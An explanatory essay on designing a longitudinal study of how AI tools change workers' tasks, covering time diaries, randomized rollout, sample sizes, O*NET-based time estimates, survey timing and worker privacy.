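To find out whether AI changes the tasks in a job, researchers would have to follow the same workers from before they get an AI tool until well after, and record the hours they spend on each task. The details of the design depend on how tasks being dropped, added, reweighted or reshaped would appear in the data.

### Telling the four changes apart

| Change | What happens to the hours | What else to record | What could look the same |
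|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Hours on a task fall to zero and stay there | Who or what does the task now | A task that comes up only a few times a year |
| Adding | Hours on a task rise from zero | Who did it before, if anyone | An old task that the first questionnaire left out |
| Reweighting | Hours move between the same tasks | How much the worker produces on each | A busy season |
| Reshaping | Hours may not move at all | Time spent writing, instructing AI, checking and correcting | No change |

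A short diary can make occasional tasks look dropped or added. Suppose a paralegal prepares court exhibits in a random quarter of weeks, and keeps a diary for one week before getting AI and one week after. Even if the job hasn't changed, there is a 19% chance (0.25 × 0.75) that exhibits will appear only in the first diary, which would look like a dropped task, and the same chance that they will appear only in the second, which would look like an added one. Two-week diaries would raise each chance to about 25%. It is better to ask workers separately which tasks they have done in the past three months, and to use the diary only for hours. If they answered correctly, the chance of wrongly recording a dropped task would be about 2%.

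To show how a job is reshaped, the diary needs separate entries for writing, instructing the AI, and checking and correcting its output. Henseke adds fitting that output into the next step of the work. He also cites a Danish survey by Holm and Lorenz, from before generative AI, in which workers who took direction from AI had less autonomy and a tighter pace than those who got information from it. Recording hours wouldn't capture that difference, so the questionnaire should cover it.

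Simple questions about change can miss shifts in how much of a job each task makes up. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), for example, proposes asking Americans whether AI has changed "the type of tasks" they perform. Surveys of firms don't fill this gap. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that 10% of American firms using AI said it replaced tasks and 11% said it created them. These are shares of firms, and a firm could be counted even if AI replaced only one task for one employee.

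### What the records need to contain

Following the same people prevents changes in staff from looking like changes in jobs. For example, a firm might have 100 paralegals who spend an average of 40% of their time drafting. If 20 who spend 60% of their time drafting leave, and the firm replaces them with 20 who spend 20%, the average falls to 32% even though the other 80 work as before.

A paralegal who becomes an analyst has a new set of tasks even if neither job has changed, so researchers would have to record every change of employer or position, including promotions, and keep following people who lose their jobs. They should also ask employers what happened to the tasks of anyone who left, because colleagues may have taken over those tasks.

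The diary has to cover the whole working week, including work done without AI. It also has to include breaks, since workers may take the time they save as leisure. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* found this in South Korea. AI agents make tasks harder to time. When METR (2026) asked programmers to time their tasks, some struggled because they did unrelated work while an agent was running. If they counted both activities in full, their recorded hours could exceed the hours they worked. Workers could instead record whichever activity had their attention, and the software could record how long the agents ran.

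Researchers need to collect the first diary before workers get the tool, because few people can reconstruct their hours from a year ago. Many workers already use AI, so it is too late to record what their jobs were like without it. For these workers, researchers can measure only the effect of the next change in tools, such as a move from a chatbot to agents, and should record what the workers used before.

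The list of tasks must be able to grow, but if researchers added "supervising AI agents" in the third round, workers could seem to have gained a task that they had been recording under "programming" for a year. Even small changes in wording can affect the answers. When the Census Bureau switched from asking businesses whether they used AI to produce goods and services to asking whether they used it in any business function, the share saying yes rose from 10% to 17%, according to Goldschlag. Workers should therefore also describe their tasks in their own words, so that researchers can reclassify all the old answers with each new list. In the round when the list changes, half of the workers could still use the old one, to show how much the list itself affects the results.

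When a worker stops doing a task, the study has to record where it went. Epoch AI's question about work once passed to other people is a start, but a fuller question would cover every dropped task and let workers answer that it went to AI, a colleague, a contractor, the customer or nobody. Researchers would also ask who used to do each added task. If several people in a workplace take part, researchers can check their answers against each other.

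Linking survey answers to official records would add data on pay and later employment without relying on workers' memory. In *AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation*, Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler combined survey answers about tasks with administrative data on careers. They found that AI had reduced abstract tasks such as gathering information and increased demand for monitoring processes. However, they inferred exposure to AI from patents, so a new study would also need to record which workers had AI and when they got it.

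### Comparing earlier and later users

These records would show how a job changed, but not whether AI was the cause. To find that out, researchers need to compare workers who have the tool with similar workers who don't have it yet. An employer could draw lots to decide which half of its teams gets the tool in January and which half gets it a year later. Suppose drafting falls from 40% to 30% of the week in the early teams, and from 40% to 37% in those still waiting. The estimated effect is a fall of 7 percentage points, because the other 3 would probably have happened anyway.

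The waiting teams stop being a fair comparison once they have the tool. In the second year, drafting's share of work might fall by 4 percentage points in the early teams, which are still adjusting, and by 4 points in the later teams, which have just started. Subtracting one fall from the other would give an estimated effect of zero, even though AI caused both. A third group that waits longer would solve this.

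The measure of change in the task bundle also needs a comparison group, because it counts increases and decreases in hours alike, so chance changes don't cancel out. In a job with two tasks, someone who drafts for 40% of one week and 60% of another shows a 20% change, even if the difference is only chance. If bundles changed by 20% on average among workers with the tool and 15% among those without it, only the 5-point difference would be evidence that the tool had an effect.

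The comparison is much weaker if workers choose for themselves whether to use AI. People who expect to gain most from it may start first, and those whose jobs are already changing may have more reason to try it.

Self-selection can bias even a randomized experiment. In August 2025 METR began paying programmers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. More programmers than in an earlier study refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The lower pay may also have put people off, since the earlier study had offered $150 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for programmers who had been in the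 earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks they probably understate the benefit.

Some participants told METR that they attempted different kinds of task when they had agents. This shift made METR's timings harder to interpret, but it would be one of the main results in a study of jobs. Such a study should therefore randomly assign the tool to workers or teams instead of to single tasks. METR warns that assigning it by worker would lead more people to refuse to take part and would make the estimates less precise. Refusals might be less common if everyone knew they would get the tool within a year. Some people would still use their own chatbots while they waited, so researchers should ask about this but keep them in the group they were assigned to.

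Colleagues can distort the result even when nobody chooses who gets the tool. If a marketer with the tool takes over two hours of analysis from an analyst still waiting for it, the comparison shows a difference of four hours, twice what the marketer gained, because the analyst also lost two. If waiting workers pick up AI habits from colleagues, the difference will be too small. Assigning the tool to whole offices that seldom pass work to one another would reduce both errors.

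### How many workers it would take

For a comparison between two equal groups, the usual formula is

Workers per group = 2 × (standard deviation)² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (difference to detect)²

The standard deviation measures how much the task share varies between workers. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the tool has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size. If the standard deviation is 15 points, a study needs 2 × 225 × 7.84 ÷ 4, or about 880, workers per group to detect a change of 2 points, which is 48 minutes in a 40-hour week.

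Measuring each worker before and after usually reduces that number, because some people always draft more than others and comparing changes removes those lasting differences. The number is multiplied by 2 × (1 − correlation between the two measurements). With a correlation of 0.7, the study needs about 530 workers per group. With a correlation of 0.4, which could happen if one-week diaries caught unusual weeks, it needs about 1,060, more than with a single measurement. Longer diaries can raise the correlation and so reduce the number of workers needed.

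The total grows quickly if researchers want a separate answer for each of 20 occupations.

| Design | Workers per group in each occupation | Total for 20 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays in the study | 530 | 21,200 |
| A fifth of workers drop out | 660 | 26,500 |
| A fifth drop out, and whole teams of ten get the tool together | 1,260 | 50,400 |

The last row assumes that 10% of the variation is between teams. Teammates then provide partly redundant information, which multiplies the number needed by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9.

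With 20 separate tests, one occupation on average would show a false effect even if AI changed nothing. A stricter threshold of 0.25% for each occupation would prevent most of these errors, but would raise the figure in the first row from 530 to about 1,010.

A cheaper study could look for larger changes. Detecting a change of 4 points instead of 2 takes a quarter as many workers, or about 5,300 in the simplest design. Workers in the Microsoft trial saved 1.3 hours a week on email, which is about 3 points. Detecting a change that large would take about 200 workers per group, assuming the same standard deviation and correlation. Researchers could also combine all 20 occupations and estimate one average effect with 1,060 workers, but the average could be zero if drafting rose in half the occupations and fell in the others.

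### Estimating hours without a diary

Two recent papers try to estimate task shares for most American occupations from O*NET's survey of how often workers do each task. They make quite different assumptions about how long a task takes each time.

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, convert each frequency category into a number of occurrences a year, such as 260 for a daily task and 4 for a task done more than once a year but not monthly. They assume that every occurrence of every task in an occupation takes equally long. On average, the three largest tasks account for about 31% of an occupation's work.

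The assumption fails badly for the paralegal who spends five minutes a day on a calendar and two weeks preparing for each of two trials a year. If these were the job's only tasks, Bouquet and Sheffi's method would count 260 occurrences of calendar work and 4 of trial preparation, and give calendar work 98% of the hours. Calendar work would actually take about 22 hours a year and trial preparation 160, so calendar work's share would be 12%.

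Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by recalculating the shares as if nonroutine tasks took longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the recalculated shares when nonroutine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long. They consider ratios above ten to one unlikely, but the ratio for the paralegal's two tasks is 960 to one.

Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, allow durations to differ. They asked a language model which of two tasks takes longer each time a worker does it, repeated this for every pair of tasks in an occupation, and turned the answers into a ranking. A computer program then looked for durations that followed the ranking and filled a seven-hour day:

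Sum, over all tasks, of times done per day × hours each time = 7

Many sets of durations can satisfy these conditions, so the program chose the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest tasks. In 64% of occupations, no solution fitted the full ranking, so the researchers relaxed part of it.

Accounting for how long tasks take changes the results a great deal. Ranking tasks by frequency alone correlated significantly with the new ranking by hours in only 131 of 876 occupations, and the average correlation among those was negative. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks are exposed to AI when core tasks get full weight and the others half, but those tasks take up only 16% of estimated working time. For actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, 37% of tasks account for 89% of the time.

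Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the estimated durations with 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations. The workers' combined rankings correlated with the estimates at 0.50 to 0.66, about as closely as individual workers' rankings matched those of their own group. This provides some support for the order of the tasks, but not for the number of hours.

These estimates could help researchers decide which tasks to list in a diary, but they can't replace the first diary. Each describes an average worker, so it can't show how one paralegal's week differs from another's. Updating them for AI would also be circular if a language model had to guess how much faster AI had made each task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that fast workers may do a task more often, which would bias the estimated shares. They also acknowledge that no data on individual workers exist at O*NET's scale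 to correct for this. A panel with diaries would provide such data for the occupations it covered.

### How often to ask

AI models improve a lot in the usual gap between surveys. METR tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, based mostly on software tasks. At that rate, it grows about tenfold between annual surveys.

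The task lengths are uncertain, but survey timing depends more on how fast those lengths grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human completion times could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

With surveys every three months, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would less than double between rounds. Jobs may change much more slowly than the models, but frequent surveys help to show what changed first. At Cabot Bank, for example, managers reorganised jobs before cheque imaging arrived. Researchers should also record the version of each tool, because teams that start a year apart may be using very different AI.

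The study would also need to last several years. At the Latin American bank, a two-year study that began when the app launched would have ended before account managers moved into business lending.

### What existing sources could contribute

| Source | Same workers over time | Hours on every task | New tasks | Who took over a task | Pay and job changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys | Only if they return to the same people | Possible with diaries | Possible with open questions | Possible, as Epoch AI shows | Only as workers report them |
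| Official registers | Yes | No, though some have total hours | No | No | Yes |
| Workplace software | Yes, until they change employer | Only work done on the system | Partly | Sometimes, if it tracks handovers | Only if the employer links them |
| AI usage records | Only if the company follows accounts | No | Partly | No | Only with a linked survey |

The Danish surveys linked to registers come closest, but they lack task diaries. In the United States, the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme tracks workers between employers, with a delay of four to six months. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, notes that it records workers' industry but not their occupation, and that most sources on American pay don't record hours worked. Some states have begun to collect job titles and total hours from employers.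 These data would help distinguish moves between jobs from changes within a job, but they wouldn't measure task shares.

Goldschlag proposes linking firms' answers about AI use to these employment records, which would let researchers see whether firms that adopted AI hired or lost different workers, but not how tasks changed for the workers who stayed. The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth will start following a new group of young Americans in 2027, and the Foundation for American Innovation wants it to include questions on AI. The survey could show how careers develop over decades, but not how experienced workers adjust now.

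No single data source meets all the requirements. The most practical design would be to recruit a new panel of workers to keep diaries, link the diaries to official records with the workers' permission, and check some of their answers against workplace software data.

### Privacy and monitoring

Records from workplace software don't depend on workers' memory, but workers may not want their employer to see them. Someone who finishes early thanks to AI has good reason to hide it if the employer might respond with more work. Monitoring could therefore distort the hours the study is trying to measure. Monitoring workers with and without AI equally would not help much, because those with AI would have more spare time to hide. An independent research team should hold the individual records, and employers should see only results for large groups.

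Software records that show more about people's work are also more intrusive. A log of which program is open shows little about what a person is doing, since an hour in a word processor could be spent writing or checking. Telling the two apart automatically might require recording keystrokes or reading the document, which could contain a client's secrets. Workers could instead note the difference in a diary, which they would keep for one week every three months, or about 8% of the year. Volunteers could also allow software records for the same weeks. Because volunteers may differ from other workers, their records would be better for testing the accuracy of the diaries than for estimating the average job.

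Records that link occupation, employer and pay could identify people even without names, since a company may have only one librarian. Statistical agencies protect people by withholding figures for small groups, but this can leave large gaps in the data. In the Census Bureau's frequent survey of businesses, about 28% of state-level figures are missing for this reason, according to Goldschlag. The same rule could hide a new task while only a few workplaces had it. Researchers could analyse the individual records in a secure facility and publish new tasks in broader categories until enough people were doing them.
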